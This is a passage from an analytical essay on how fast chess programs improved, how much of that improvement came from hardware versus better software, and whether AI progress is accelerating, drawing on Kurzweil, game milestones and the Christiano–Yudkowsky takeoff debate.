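AI Impacts examined these ratings for sudden leaps in a single year. It assumed a straight-line trend and measured each jump in years of progress at the usual rate. It found no jump as large as ten years. The four-year jump of 2008 came when the leading rating rose from 2935 to 3238. Until then the leading rating had risen about 57 points a year, so the 303-point rise equaled that year's normal gain plus a little over four more years of progress.

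Some of that gain came from faster computers, which the testers adopted in the same year that Rybka 3 came out. In a 2013 report that AI Impacts quotes, Katja Grace noted that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the time. Subtracting those points leaves about 180 for Rybka itself, still more than three years of progress. Progress at the top then stalled, and the top rating in 2013 was 3241, three points higher than five years earlier.

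In the Swedish ratings, progress was slower in the second half of the period than in the first, which counts against the claim that AI progress speeds itself up. The absence of big jumps is weaker evidence against it, because a pace that rose a little every year would also produce no jumps.

Moravec's chart shows a similar overall speed, about 46 points a year from 1956 to 1997. Thompson and colleagues found a slower rise of 37.6 points a year by fitting a straight line to ratings they collected for programs from 1957 to 2019. The ratings are based on games against people up to 2006 and on the World Computer Chess Championship after that. Their line is fitted to both strong and weak programs, while the other series follow only the best. A straight line has the same slope throughout, so the fit is no evidence that programs improved at a constant rate.

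Chess programs therefore improved at a steady or slowing pace. The pace fell somewhat on the Swedish list, and the ratings from earlier decades are too rough to distinguish a steady climb from a gentle slowdown. The pace rises only if we guess a high rating for Bernstein's program.

The record is still exponential if measured in odds instead of ratings, since at 50 points a year a program's odds against a fixed opponent double about every two and a half years. It would be super-exponential only if the yearly gain in points kept rising, which didn't happen in chess.

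### What forecasters expected

In a 1958 paper, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1967, the best program was Mac Hack. Simon watched it beat Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher and well-known AI sceptic, and enjoyed what he called "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" (feeble players). Simon and Newell were right that a computer would eventually do it, but it took forty years from Bernstein's program. Programs would have had to gain 190 rating points a year to get from 800 to 2700 in ten years, but they gained about 66 a year.

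In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He wasn't claiming that a machine could never do it, and his own strength made the bet a good one. At the end of the ten years his FIDE rating was 2320, or roughly 2420 on the US scale, where Mac Hack had been rated 1529. To catch up with him by then, programs would have needed to gain nearly 90 points a year.

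Levy later said that until 1977 he saw no point in playing a formal match, because no program was good enough. Then Chess 4.5 began doing well, and he decided it was time "to defend the human race against the coming invasion". He beat its successor, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½ in September 1978. He beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 but lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in December 1989. At the pace of 1968 to 1978, the best program would have caught up with him in about 1985, so programs reached his level slightly later than that pace implied, if anything.

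Sceptics also made mistakes. Edward Lasker, another International Master, had maintained that computers couldn't play like a master. In 1978, after losing games to Chess 4.7, he took it back.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the closest forecast. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he extrapolated from the improvement of chess programs and predicted that one would beat the world champion before the end of the century. He is usually credited with predicting 1998, and Deep Blue won in 1997. A simple straight-line projection of ratings gives much the same date. In 1989, Deep Thought stood at about 2450 on FIDE's scale and Kasparov at 2775. A machine gaining 46 points a year would close that gap in about seven years, in 1996.

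Kurzweil's method works only where the pace stays about the same, as it did in chess. If progress had accelerated, his straight line would have given a date much too late. He was also somewhat lucky, because a machine of roughly Kasparov's strength could easily have lost a six-game match, as Deep Blue did in 1996. If he had been forecasting when a program's rating would pass every human's, 1998 would have been eight years too early, according to AI Impacts.

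### AlphaZero and Stockfish's neural network

AlphaZero is the best candidate in chess for the sudden speedup that the snowball claim predicts. This program, built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the conventional program Stockfish in 2017. It did not use the rules for judging positions that people had spent decades refining for conventional programs.

Ratings rose much less than the headlines suggested. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the keepers of the rating lists couldn't test it. AI Impacts estimated its rating at just below 3500 from a small, unclearly labeled chart that DeepMind had published. Komodo led the Swedish list in 2017 with 3406, and Stockfish 9 led it a year later with 3502. If DeepMind's scale matches the Swedish one, which is far from certain, AlphaZero was less than two years ahead of the ordinary trend.

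The conventional programs then caught up. In January 2020 the Stockfish developers announced that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. They also estimated that, on an ordinary four-core PC, it could match the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time. Three months earlier, Stockfish had won a major computer championship by beating a version of Leela, an engine that also relies on a neural network. Leela's successors stayed near the top. One of them led the final Swedish lists of 2022 and 2023, three and then eight points above the Stockfish version that had led in 2021. AlphaZero changed how people built chess programs, but I can't find a change in the ratings trend at 2017.

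The change in September 2020 had a bigger effect. Until then Stockfish had scored positions as Shannon suggested, with a formula built from chess concepts, though far more elaborate than his. For version 12 the Stockfish team added a small neural network, trained on the scores of millions of positions, and kept the usual search. They took the idea from programs for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the improvement over version 11 at about 130 Elo points. On the Computer Chess Index it was 168 points in short games, 105 in long games and 90 in very long ones.

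The Index also gives release dates, so we can compare the pace before, during and after the change. The figures are points gained per year.

| Period | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 to January 2020 | 38 | 48 | 22 |
| January 2020 to October 2021 | 163 | 110 | 93 |
| October 2021 to January 2026 | 25 | 11 | 14 |

For nearly two years Stockfish improved at two to four times its earlier rate, first because of the network itself and then, in versions 13 and 14, because of further work. Since then it has improved more slowly than it did before the speedup. Over the whole eight years it gained an average of 59 points a year in short games, 42 in long ones and 34 in very long ones, which is about what chess programs had been gaining for decades.

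It is harder to say why ratings flattened. Felten argued in 2018 that the best programs are close to perfect play. If so, better judgement can win few extra games, and ratings could slow even if programmers still have new ideas. The Swedish list slowed even more sharply, rising only 13 points from 2020 to 2023. But the same version of the same program led the list in both 2022 and 2023, so by then it may have been missing some of the latest progress. The testers closed it at the end of 2023.

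The newest release, Stockfish 19, might be a sign of another burst. The developers credited Stockfish 16, 17 and 18 with gains of up to 50, 46 and 46 points over the previous major version, and each took between 14 and 17 months. They credited Stockfish 19 with up to 44 points after only seven months, going by the release date of 5 September in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). But these gains are the developers' own best cases, and the Computer Chess Index recorded between 10 and 31 points for version 18, not 46. When version 19 came out, the testers whose lists Banks posts were only just starting its first matches.

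## What raised chess ratings: computing power and better programs

For decades the best chess programs gained something like 50 rating points a year, while the computers that ran them became millions of times faster. A steady gain is about what that much extra speed should produce, because each further move of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions a program has to search. Programmers also wrote better programs over the same decades, and estimates of computing power's share of the improvement range from a third to nine tenths.

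### Why exponential growth in compute gives a straight line

Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position. Later writers usually say 35. At 35 moves per position, a full search six plies deep covers 35^6 positions, or about 1.8 billion.

A method called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work without changing the move the program picks. In the earlier example, White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and each reply leads to two evaluations. Suppose the program has already calculated that A is worth +2. It then examines reply B2, which holds White to 0. Black can always choose B2, so B is worth at most 0 and White will play A, whatever B1 leads to. The program can therefore skip the two evaluations under B1, +9 and +5.

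The program can save one more evaluation under A by looking at A2 before A1. A2 is worth +2, and the first position under A1 is worth +3, so Black won't choose A1 and the program can skip the other position there, worth +1. It then reaches the same answer with five evaluations instead of eight.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the replies. A program that followed the original table's order, A1, A2, B1, B2, would have to evaluate all eight positions. This dependence on order is one reason iterative deepening helped so much.

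*A short history of computer chess* says that alpha-beta pruning examines only about the square root of the number of positions in the full tree when moves are searched in a good order. The six-ply search shrinks from 1.8 billion positions to fewer than 100,000, and each further ply multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35. Real programs behaved much like this. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that one more ply required six times the speed, and the short history gives a factor of five.

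In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how many rating points an extra ply of search adds. He had his machine Belle play twenty-game matches against itself, with one copy searching deeper than the other. The three-ply copy scored 4 points against the four-ply copy, which scored 5½ against the five-ply copy. By the Elo formula, the deeper copy was 241 points stronger in the first match and 168 points stronger in the second. With only twenty games per match, each figure has an error of about 100 points either way, but *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) gives the overall finding as about 200 points per ply between ratings of 1400 and 2000.

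So a ply costs six times the compute and brings 200 points. Ten times the compute buys about 1.3 plies, or 257 points:

points gained = 257 × log10(new compute / old compute).

If compute doubles every two years, the formula gives a steady gain of 39 points a year. If it doubles every 18 months, the gain is 52 points a year. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) attributes the straight line in chess ratings to Moore's law, the decades-long pattern in which the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years. The tree of moves grows exponentially with depth, but computing power grew exponentially with time, and the two roughly cancelled out.

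The line would have flattened if computer speed had not grown exponentially. Suppose speed had instead increased by the same amount each decade, reaching 11, 21 and 31 times its original level after one, two and three decades. Ratings would have risen by 268 points in the first decade, 72 in the second and 43 in the third.

### Where an extra ply is worth less

Prost's explanation assumes that a ply is worth the same at every level of play. Ken Thompson's results already contradicted that, because the gain per ply shrank once Belle passed a rating of 2000 and a depth of seven plies. Newborn found the same in a similar study at greater depths.

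*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the exercise with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version. The program played against itself with one side's thinking time cut in half, then in half again, through twelve halvings. Each row of the table covers an eightfold increase in compute.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,100 | 1903 to 2716 | 813 |
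| 34,100 to 273,100 | 2716 to 3030 | 314 |
| 273,100 to 2.2 million | 3030 to 3240 | 210 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3240 to 3302 | 62 |

Multiplying compute by the same factor added thirteen times as many points at the bottom of the range as at the top. The individual steps are noisy, and games between copies of one program exaggerate rating differences, so the figure of 813 is probably too high. The decline in gains also varies between programs. Hippke cites a similar test of another engine, Houdini 3, which still gained 70 points per doubling at up to 4 million positions a move. Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 points per doubling at about 1 million.

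Test data from the Stockfish project, reposted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), show the same tendency on a smaller scale. A 1% increase in speed adds 2.1 points when each side has about ten seconds for the game, but only 1.4 when each has about a minute.

If programmers had stopped work in 1980 and only moved their programs to faster machines, ratings would have risen more and more slowly. Ratings kept rising at a roughly steady rate because people kept writing programs that made better use of the extra speed. Modern engines spend very little time on most moves, which is Shannon's old idea of selective search. Pope, in the forum thread *Multi-Threading at Root* (2025), estimates that each further ply multiplies Stockfish's work by only about 1.8. At that rate, a machine ten times as fast can search nearly four plies deeper instead of 1.3.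 Each ply adds fewer rating points than it did for Belle, but Pope estimates that doubling the speed adds 50 to 80 points, or 170 to 270 for a tenfold increase. Belle gained 257 points from a tenfold increase, at a level of play more than a thousand points lower.

### The regression that credits compute with almost everything

Neil Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with their compute, measured in positions per second. Compute grew by an average of 38% a year, or about tenfold every seven years. Among the 31 programs in their main regression, those with ten times the compute were rated 242 points higher on average, and differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

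These figures imply that better programs added very little to ratings. Growth in computing power of 38% a year is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that adds about 34 points a year. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, which leaves less than 4 points for everything else, including better programs.

The 242 is a believable number. It is close to Belle's 257, and the Deep Blue team assumed 200 points per tenfold when planning the hardware they would need to beat Kasparov. But a straight line hides the shrinking returns. The fitted line is

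rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second).

The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* reports that Belle searched 160,000 positions a second by 1980. At that speed, the line gives a rating of 2337, close to the 2363 that Belle scored in its best-known tournament. At Deep Blue's 200 million, it gives 3087, nearly 400 points above Moravec's figure and far above any human rating on record.

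A more serious problem is that compute and programming skill both rose throughout the period. Suppose that ten times the compute adds only 120 points, and that compute grows tenfold about every seven years, so faster machines add about 17 points a year. If better programs add another 17, ratings rise by 34 points a year. A regression of ratings on compute will then fit almost perfectly and give about 240 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is twice the true effect, because the estimate includes the gains from better programs, which the regression can't separate from the gains from compute when both rise together.

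Measuring compute in positions per second makes it even harder to separate the effect of computing power from that of better programs. More efficient code raises the number of positions per second on the same computer, while adding chess knowledge to the evaluation lowers it.

Thompson and colleagues know that correlation is weak evidence, so they offer two other arguments. First, engineers in the fields they studied have run experiments showing that more compute gives better results, as when weather forecasters let a calculation run for two hours instead of one. Thompson and colleagues admit in a footnote that chess after 1997 may be an exception, because the computers used became cheaper and people may have been less careful to prove that extra compute helped. Second, the owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, which they probably would not have done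 without some benefit. Both arguments support the undisputed claim that compute improves play, but they don't show whether ten times the compute adds 242 rating points or 120.

An appendix to the paper addresses that question more directly by testing whether ratings rose more between data points when compute also rose more. This method, called first differences, removes the correlation that any two series show simply because both rise over time. For Go, the estimate drops only from 246 rating points per tenfold increase in compute to 209. For chess, it drops from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, so the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to about 200. Changes in compute explain just 3% of the changes in rating.

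The paper calls this test harsh because it counts only immediate effects, and programmers may need years to exploit new hardware. That objection is fair. The chess data in the appendix also look very noisy. The regression's typical error is 1,767 points, almost the whole distance from a beginner to a world champion, so I suspect a misprint or a problem with the data. I wouldn't put much weight on the 93, but the 242 clearly relies on the shared trend.

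The paper also fits the logarithm of the rating and gets an exponent of 0.05, which means that doubling the compute raises a rating by about 3.5%. That figure can be ignored because a percentage of an Elo rating has no meaning.

### Holding the hardware or the program fixed

Grace estimated software's contribution by subtracting hardware's share from total progress. In six areas of computing, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers, she found that software had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of all progress. In chess, she attributed to software about half of the gain of roughly 50 rating points a year, though she called the estimates of hardware's share "very noisy".

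*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains that Grace used published results to estimate how many points a doubling of hardware adds, calculated how many doublings Moore's law supplied, and credited the rest of the improvement to software. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore causes an equal and opposite error in the software estimate. If compute doubles every two years and each doubling adds 60 points, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained per year, but only 20 if each doubling adds 40.

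Her sources disagreed by more than that. Chess forum users estimated that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. When the Swedish testers changed computers in 2008, the average program gained 120 points, but the new machines also had four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. After allowing for those differences, Grace attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubled speed.

She also had a comparison of programs on equivalent hardware, which is better evidence than subtraction. Rybka 4.1 rated 204 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Programmers made that improvement in seven years at most. At the less than 4 points a year left for software in the regression, it would have taken more than fifty years.

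Levy and Newborn's estimate of 200 points per ply has the same flaw as the regression. They supported it by showing that the best programs gained 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace points out that if the extra plies explained the whole gain, programmers would have achieved almost nothing in those eleven years.

Experiments can avoid the problem by changing one thing at a time. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how an old engine would do on a modern computer, and Hippke tried to find out in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Hippke first played Stockfish against Rebel 6, from a line of programs that ranked among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows Rebel was much weaker but not by how much.

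Hippke then matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version was 379 points weaker on a rating list that includes many different engines, and 631 points weaker in the Stockfish team's own tests of one version against another. A good home processor of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, about 50% of the first deficit and 30% of the second. It needed 32 times the compute to play as well as Stockfish 13. Hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress in computer chess and better algorithms explain the rest.

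That calculation overstates compute's share. Both deficits compare the two versions on equal or equivalent hardware, so they measure only the improvement in the program. The total progress from a 2013 program on a 2013 machine to a 2021 program on a 2021 machine also includes the gain from hardware. With the smaller deficit, the total is 379 points from the program plus 189 from hardware, or 568, so compute's share is a third. With the larger deficit, it is less than a quarter.

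The 32-fold result implies a similar split without using rating gaps. Better programming was equivalent to five doublings of compute, and faster processors supplied three more, or three eighths of the total. Hippke tested only games lasting 30 seconds or less, so the split might be different at tournament speed.

The next table converts the three estimates to points per year, using the 379-point deficit for Stockfish.

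| Estimate | Period | Total gain a year | From compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 38 | 34 | 90% |
| Grace | About four decades to 2013 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | 2013–2021 | 71 | 24 | 33% |

Estimates of compute's share of the rating gains range from a third to nine tenths, but estimates of the points it added are much closer, at 24 to 34 a year. The shares differ mostly because the estimates of total gains differ. The regression includes weak programs as well as strong ones, so its line rises more slowly than a record of the best programs. The Stockfish comparison covers a period in which one very good team improved its program quickly and then added a neural network. The results are compatible if faster computers added about 25 points a year throughout, perhaps somewhat more in the early decades, when searching an extra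 ply raised ratings most, and better programs added an amount that varied. I think the regression's 34 is best read as an upper limit.

### The 47 years with slower computers or better programs

On any of these estimates, chess programs improved steadily only because the computing power they ran on grew exponentially. It grew 38% a year, or about 400,000-fold in the forty years between Bernstein's program and Deep Blue. Most of that growth came from chess programmers buying chips that other people had improved for reasons unrelated to chess.

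Thompson and colleagues found the same relationship in weather forecasting. The error of three-day temperature forecasts fell by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in compute. American forecasters increased their compute nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017.

Chess programs' ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2700 in 1997, or about 48 points a year. If half of that gain came from better programs, as Grace estimated, ratings would have risen by only 24 points a year had computers stayed as fast as the IBM 704 that ran Bernstein's program. Programs would then reach Deep Blue's level in about 2037, 87 years after Shannon's paper instead of 47. If better programs supplied only a tenth of the gain, as the regression implies, the same rise would take four centuries.

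Spending mattered too. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. If IBM hadn't paid for an exceptional machine, the 47 years would probably have been several years longer, since home computers didn't reach Deep Blue's level until about 2006.

Better programs could have shortened the wait. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997, about nine years before the home programs of the time reached that level. An earlier version of the estimate used a cruder measure of processor speed and gave 1994 instead.

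Hippke's figures suggest an even earlier date for games at tournament speed. In the test of Stockfish 8 against itself, it reached Kasparov's level at about 86,000 positions a move, which Deep Blue could examine in less than a thousandth of a second. A Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, so it would need about 14 seconds a move, and tournament players usually have around three minutes. Even a 386 processor from 1989, at 1,000 positions a second, would need only a minute and a half. These estimates are rough at best. Hippke warns that speeds on machines this old could be wrong by a factor of a few, old computers had little memory, and a rating from games between programs doesn't translate exactly into a human one. Still, computers of the early 1990s were probably fast enough to play at Kasparov's level if they had had a better program.

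Grace looked for a burst of progress from open-source chess programs and didn't find one in the ratings up to 2013. Sharing code might have been expected to make progress accelerate, because each programmer could start from what others had worked out. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top-rated engine in 2013, said that twenty years earlier he would have had to invent every part himself, and he credited two open-source engines with much of his program's strength. Sharing may still have helped by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

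Nobody could simply have written Stockfish in 1995, because its developers typically need tens of thousands of games to measure the small rating differences between successive versions. A top home processor of 2021 ran the program about 11,500 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium, so a week of testing on the newer machine would have taken about 220 years on the older one. Some of the gains attributed to better programs in these comparisons therefore also depended on faster computers.

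## Whether machines mastered later tasks in less time

Chess was one of the first tasks AI researchers worked on, so perhaps it took decades only because they started early. People who make the interval argument assume something like this.

Shrinking intervals show that progress is accelerating only if the tasks are about equally hard, since the later ones may otherwise just have been easier. Each interval also has to start and end at the same stage of its task, so the 47 years of chess can't be compared with the six months in which Anthropic's model overtook Jones. Finally, the list of tasks has to be representative. If it leaves out tasks that machines took very long to master, or still haven't mastered, the intervals can shrink even if progress isn't accelerating.

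### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, whose chess forecast was close, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He claims that technology, like biological evolution, speeds up its own progress, because people use the methods from one stage to create the next. He also argues that a technology attracts more money as it becomes more cost-effective, and that although each method eventually runs out of potential, another replaces it and growth continues.

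Much of Kurzweil's evidence is that major technical changes took less and less time. The first tools took tens of thousands of years, a major change around the year 1000 took a century or two, and by 2001 such changes took only a few years. He concluded that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2001.

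That figure is too high even on his own assumption, though the error hardly affects his argument. He appears to apply each decade's final rate to the whole decade, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on. If the rate doubles smoothly, the century's total is about 14,800 years.

*Appendix L*, an essay on Kurzweil's ideas, raises an objection that sounds more serious but rests on a miscalculation. Kurzweil had predicted that the world would make twenty years of progress in 14 years, and then the same again in seven. *Appendix L* keeps halving the time and finds that the fifteenth block of progress would take about eight hours, which it calls absurd. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the time per block doesn't halve. The blocks would take roughly 13 years, 7 years and 4½ years, and the fifteenth would take about eleven months, which is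 still extraordinary.

Kurzweil's best-measured example is computing. He plotted 49 machines and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. This growth was super-exponential, but it was growth in an input to AI. In chess, an exponentially growing input produced a roughly steady rise in ratings.

Critics usually complain that Kurzweil chose his milestones in hindsight. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near* suggests he may have cherry-picked them and adds that many technologies have violated his law. Kurzweil answered the charge of cherry-picking by combining fifteen lists of key events, most of them from other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He plotted the time between each event and the next, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and the intervals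 again shrank steadily towards the present.

The reply addresses the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but the people who compiled the other lists also lived at the end of the period they described. They knew far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, so they could divide it more finely. A historian writing in the year 10,000 might not give the personal computer and the Web separate entries.

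The way the graph is constructed also produces part of the result. Intervals near the present have to be short, however fast or slow progress is. The gap between an event ten years ago and the next one on the graph can't be longer than ten years, whereas the gap after an event a billion years ago could be hundreds of millions of years.

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports that Kurzweil's milestones follow a hyperbolic curve, the kind that reaches infinity at a definite date. This fit is weak evidence for the law, because choosing milestones in hindsight would also make them appear closer together toward the present.

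### Five games by one rule

Games allow a stricter comparison because each has a first program and a recognisable set of best players. The table shows the time from the first program for each game (for chess, the first that could play a full game) to the first program that beat the best humans.

| Game | First program | Victory over the best humans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1952 | 1994, Chinook | 42 |
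| Chess | 1957 | 1997, Deep Blue | 40 |
| Go | 1968 | 2017, AlphaGo | 49 |
| Poker | Early 1970s | 2017, Libratus | About 45 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | Only high professional level | None |

Christopher Strachey's draughts program ran in Manchester in 1952. *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games* (Wagner, 2017) gives the end dates for draughts and poker. Chinook's win at draughts is open to question because the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill and withdrew from the 1994 match while the score was level. Nicolas Findler's group wrote some of the earliest poker programs, and Libratus later beat four of the world's top players at no-limit Texas hold'em.

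The Go dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program for his thesis, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. StarCraft, a real-time war game, included computer opponents when it went on sale in 1998.

By this rule, Go took nine years longer than chess, and no completed game took less time than chess. The intervals don't shrink across the four completed games, but programmers started on all four within about twenty years of each other, so the table is little evidence about tasks begun later.

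StarCraft looks like the exception. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the game. But anyone who started on a game in 1998 could use computers hundreds of thousands of times faster than those of 1957, so a later start shortens the interval even if success at earlier games contributed nothing.

A list of only completed tasks can also show a speedup that didn't happen, because it leaves out recent tasks that are taking longer. Suppose that tasks take anywhere from 10 to 50 years, with every length equally common, and that this never changes. By 2026, people have finished all the tasks they began in 1970, which took 30 years on average. Of the tasks begun in 2000, they have finished only those that took 26 years or less, with an average of 18. For tasks begun in 2010, the average is 13. The average falls even though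 nobody is working faster. To avoid this error, the list has to include unfinished tasks and the time people have already spent on them.

### From beginner to champion

The 49-year figure for chess runs from beginner to superhuman level, so it leaves out the time when programs could barely play. AI Impacts gives over 30 years for both Go and draughts by the same measure. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs to be sorted into categories, programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

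Chess took 49 years, Go over 30, StarCraft about 20 and ImageNet 3, which looks like strong support for the interval argument.

The Go figure is only a lower limit. Grace thinks Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987, but early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. They could have reached that level at any time after 1968, so Go could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years. The end date is more certain. A version of AlphaGo from October 2017 beat the May version in 89 out of 100 games. Under the odds rule that Elo ratings follow, the October version would have beaten Ke Jie more than half the time if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against him.

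Other games do not fit the pattern of later tasks taking less time. Machines mastered draughts before chess and crossed its human range in less time. Backgammon took about two decades, according to *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015). Grace also found that machine translation and automatic driving seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human ability, and that the clearest cases of machines crossing it quickly were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

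ImageNet is a narrow task of this sort, and its human range is also narrow, from a person who hasn't practised the categories to one who has. The human range in chess spans about 2,000 rating points, from a beginner to the best player who ever lived. Chess programs typically gained about 150 points in three years, enough to overtake someone who had practised for a while. Three years of progress on ImageNet may therefore have been no faster than progress in chess.

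### The dispute over AlphaGo

AlphaGo is the strongest case in games for a sudden gain. In late 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued over what it meant, and Scott Alexander summarised their dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, as chess programs did, while Yudkowsky expects abrupt gains and cites AlphaGo as an example.

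Christiano first argued that AlphaGo was less of a jump than people thought. Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the number of extra pieces a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is roughly on trend.

But DeepMind kept improving the program, and a later version that learned only by playing itself was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. Christiano first estimated that it was about five years ahead of schedule. After working through the figures and allowing for extra hardware and the way self-play inflates ratings, he settled on about ten. The biggest jump in chess equaled about four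 years of progress, so Go had a break in its trend that chess lacked.

The two men disagreed about the cause. Christiano pointed out that hardly anyone had invested in Go. Easy improvements can go unmade for years in a neglected field, until the first well-funded team makes them all at once. If companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, he expects them to find most improvements early and in small steps, with far fewer surprises like AlphaGo.

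Yudkowsky thinks that some inventions don't work at all until someone finds the key idea. He argues that the Wright brothers didn't build a slightly better version of an aeroplane that already flew. He also suspected that Christiano had chosen, with hindsight, to measure progress in stones because they made the graph smooth. Christiano replied that the graph was older than AlphaGo and that each stone was just a fixed number of Elo points. His reply answers the suspicion about the measure but doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main point.

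The essayist Gwern Branwen made that point more precisely in comments that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He wrote that progress with the previous method of playing Go had stalled, and that programs using only that method still can't approach human champions. In his view, a long trend is a stack of S-shaped curves, and it continues only if somebody finds the next one. Kurzweil also describes one method replacing another, but he is confident that a replacement always arrives.

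Chess is a small test of Yudkowsky's view. During the debate he guessed that the chess graph would rise a little faster around Deep Blue, level off, and then jump with DeepMind's programs, though he said he held no strong opinion. The ratings did not rise faster around Deep Blue or jump in 2017. The closest thing to a jump was Stockfish's rapid gain after 2020.

AlphaGo gives only limited support to the claim that AI progress speeds itself up. If the jump came from new money, it reflects DeepMind's budget. If it came from a new idea, later ideas won't necessarily arrive any sooner. But AlphaGo did rely on a type of neural network that researchers had developed largely for recognising images, so progress on one task made another easier once people applied the method to it.

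Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a bet about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win a little more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This should move people only slightly towards Yudkowsky's view, because the two forecasts were close.

### Why the human range might be wide

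Yudkowsky argues that the difference in intelligence between a dull person and a brilliant one is small, which would make the slow progress in chess and Go puzzling. He says that on almost any objective scale, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. A machine that took decades to reach the chimpanzee's level might therefore pass through the human range in days. After Grace's evidence changed his mind, Alexander tried to explain how Grace and Yudkowsky could both be right.

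Grace suggested that human ability varies widely because people carry different numbers of harmful mutations. Alexander thought this explained why people's abilities vary, but not why the variation should be large compared with the gap between people and mice.

Alexander also considered the explanation that brains didn't evolve to play chess. A child with a powerful computer that can only run Minecraft could build a calculator out of blocks inside the game, but it would be very slow. People might play chess in a similarly roundabout way, some far more efficiently than others. Driving doesn't fit this explanation well, because it uses the eyesight and coordination that brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers.

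Alternatively, machines may be superhuman at some parts of a task and very bad at others. Self-driving cars react faster than people but handle ice worse. Their average performance could then stay within the human range for a long time, although Alexander found it surprising that the average would fall there so often.

The explanation he found most complete is that people are so far beyond other animals that even a small fraction of that gap is large. In one sample of 46 adult men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The range among the men was almost as large as the gap between the smallest of their brains and a large chimpanzee brain. If ability varies in the same way, a steadily improving machine would need a long time to cross the human range.

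Progress could still be fast, as Alexander noticed. Evolution produced the gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and people quickly by its own standards, which suggests that intelligence may be easy to increase once the right design exists. Grace roughly estimated how easy. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. From the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she calculated that doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300 points. A gain of 2,000 points would then take about seven doublings instead of 33 to 67. She called each step of the calculation problematic, with good reason, since nobody has observed a human brain twice the normal size. Still, the estimate shows why the slow progress in chess might not carry over to a machine that thinks more like people do.

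### Benchmarks that last months

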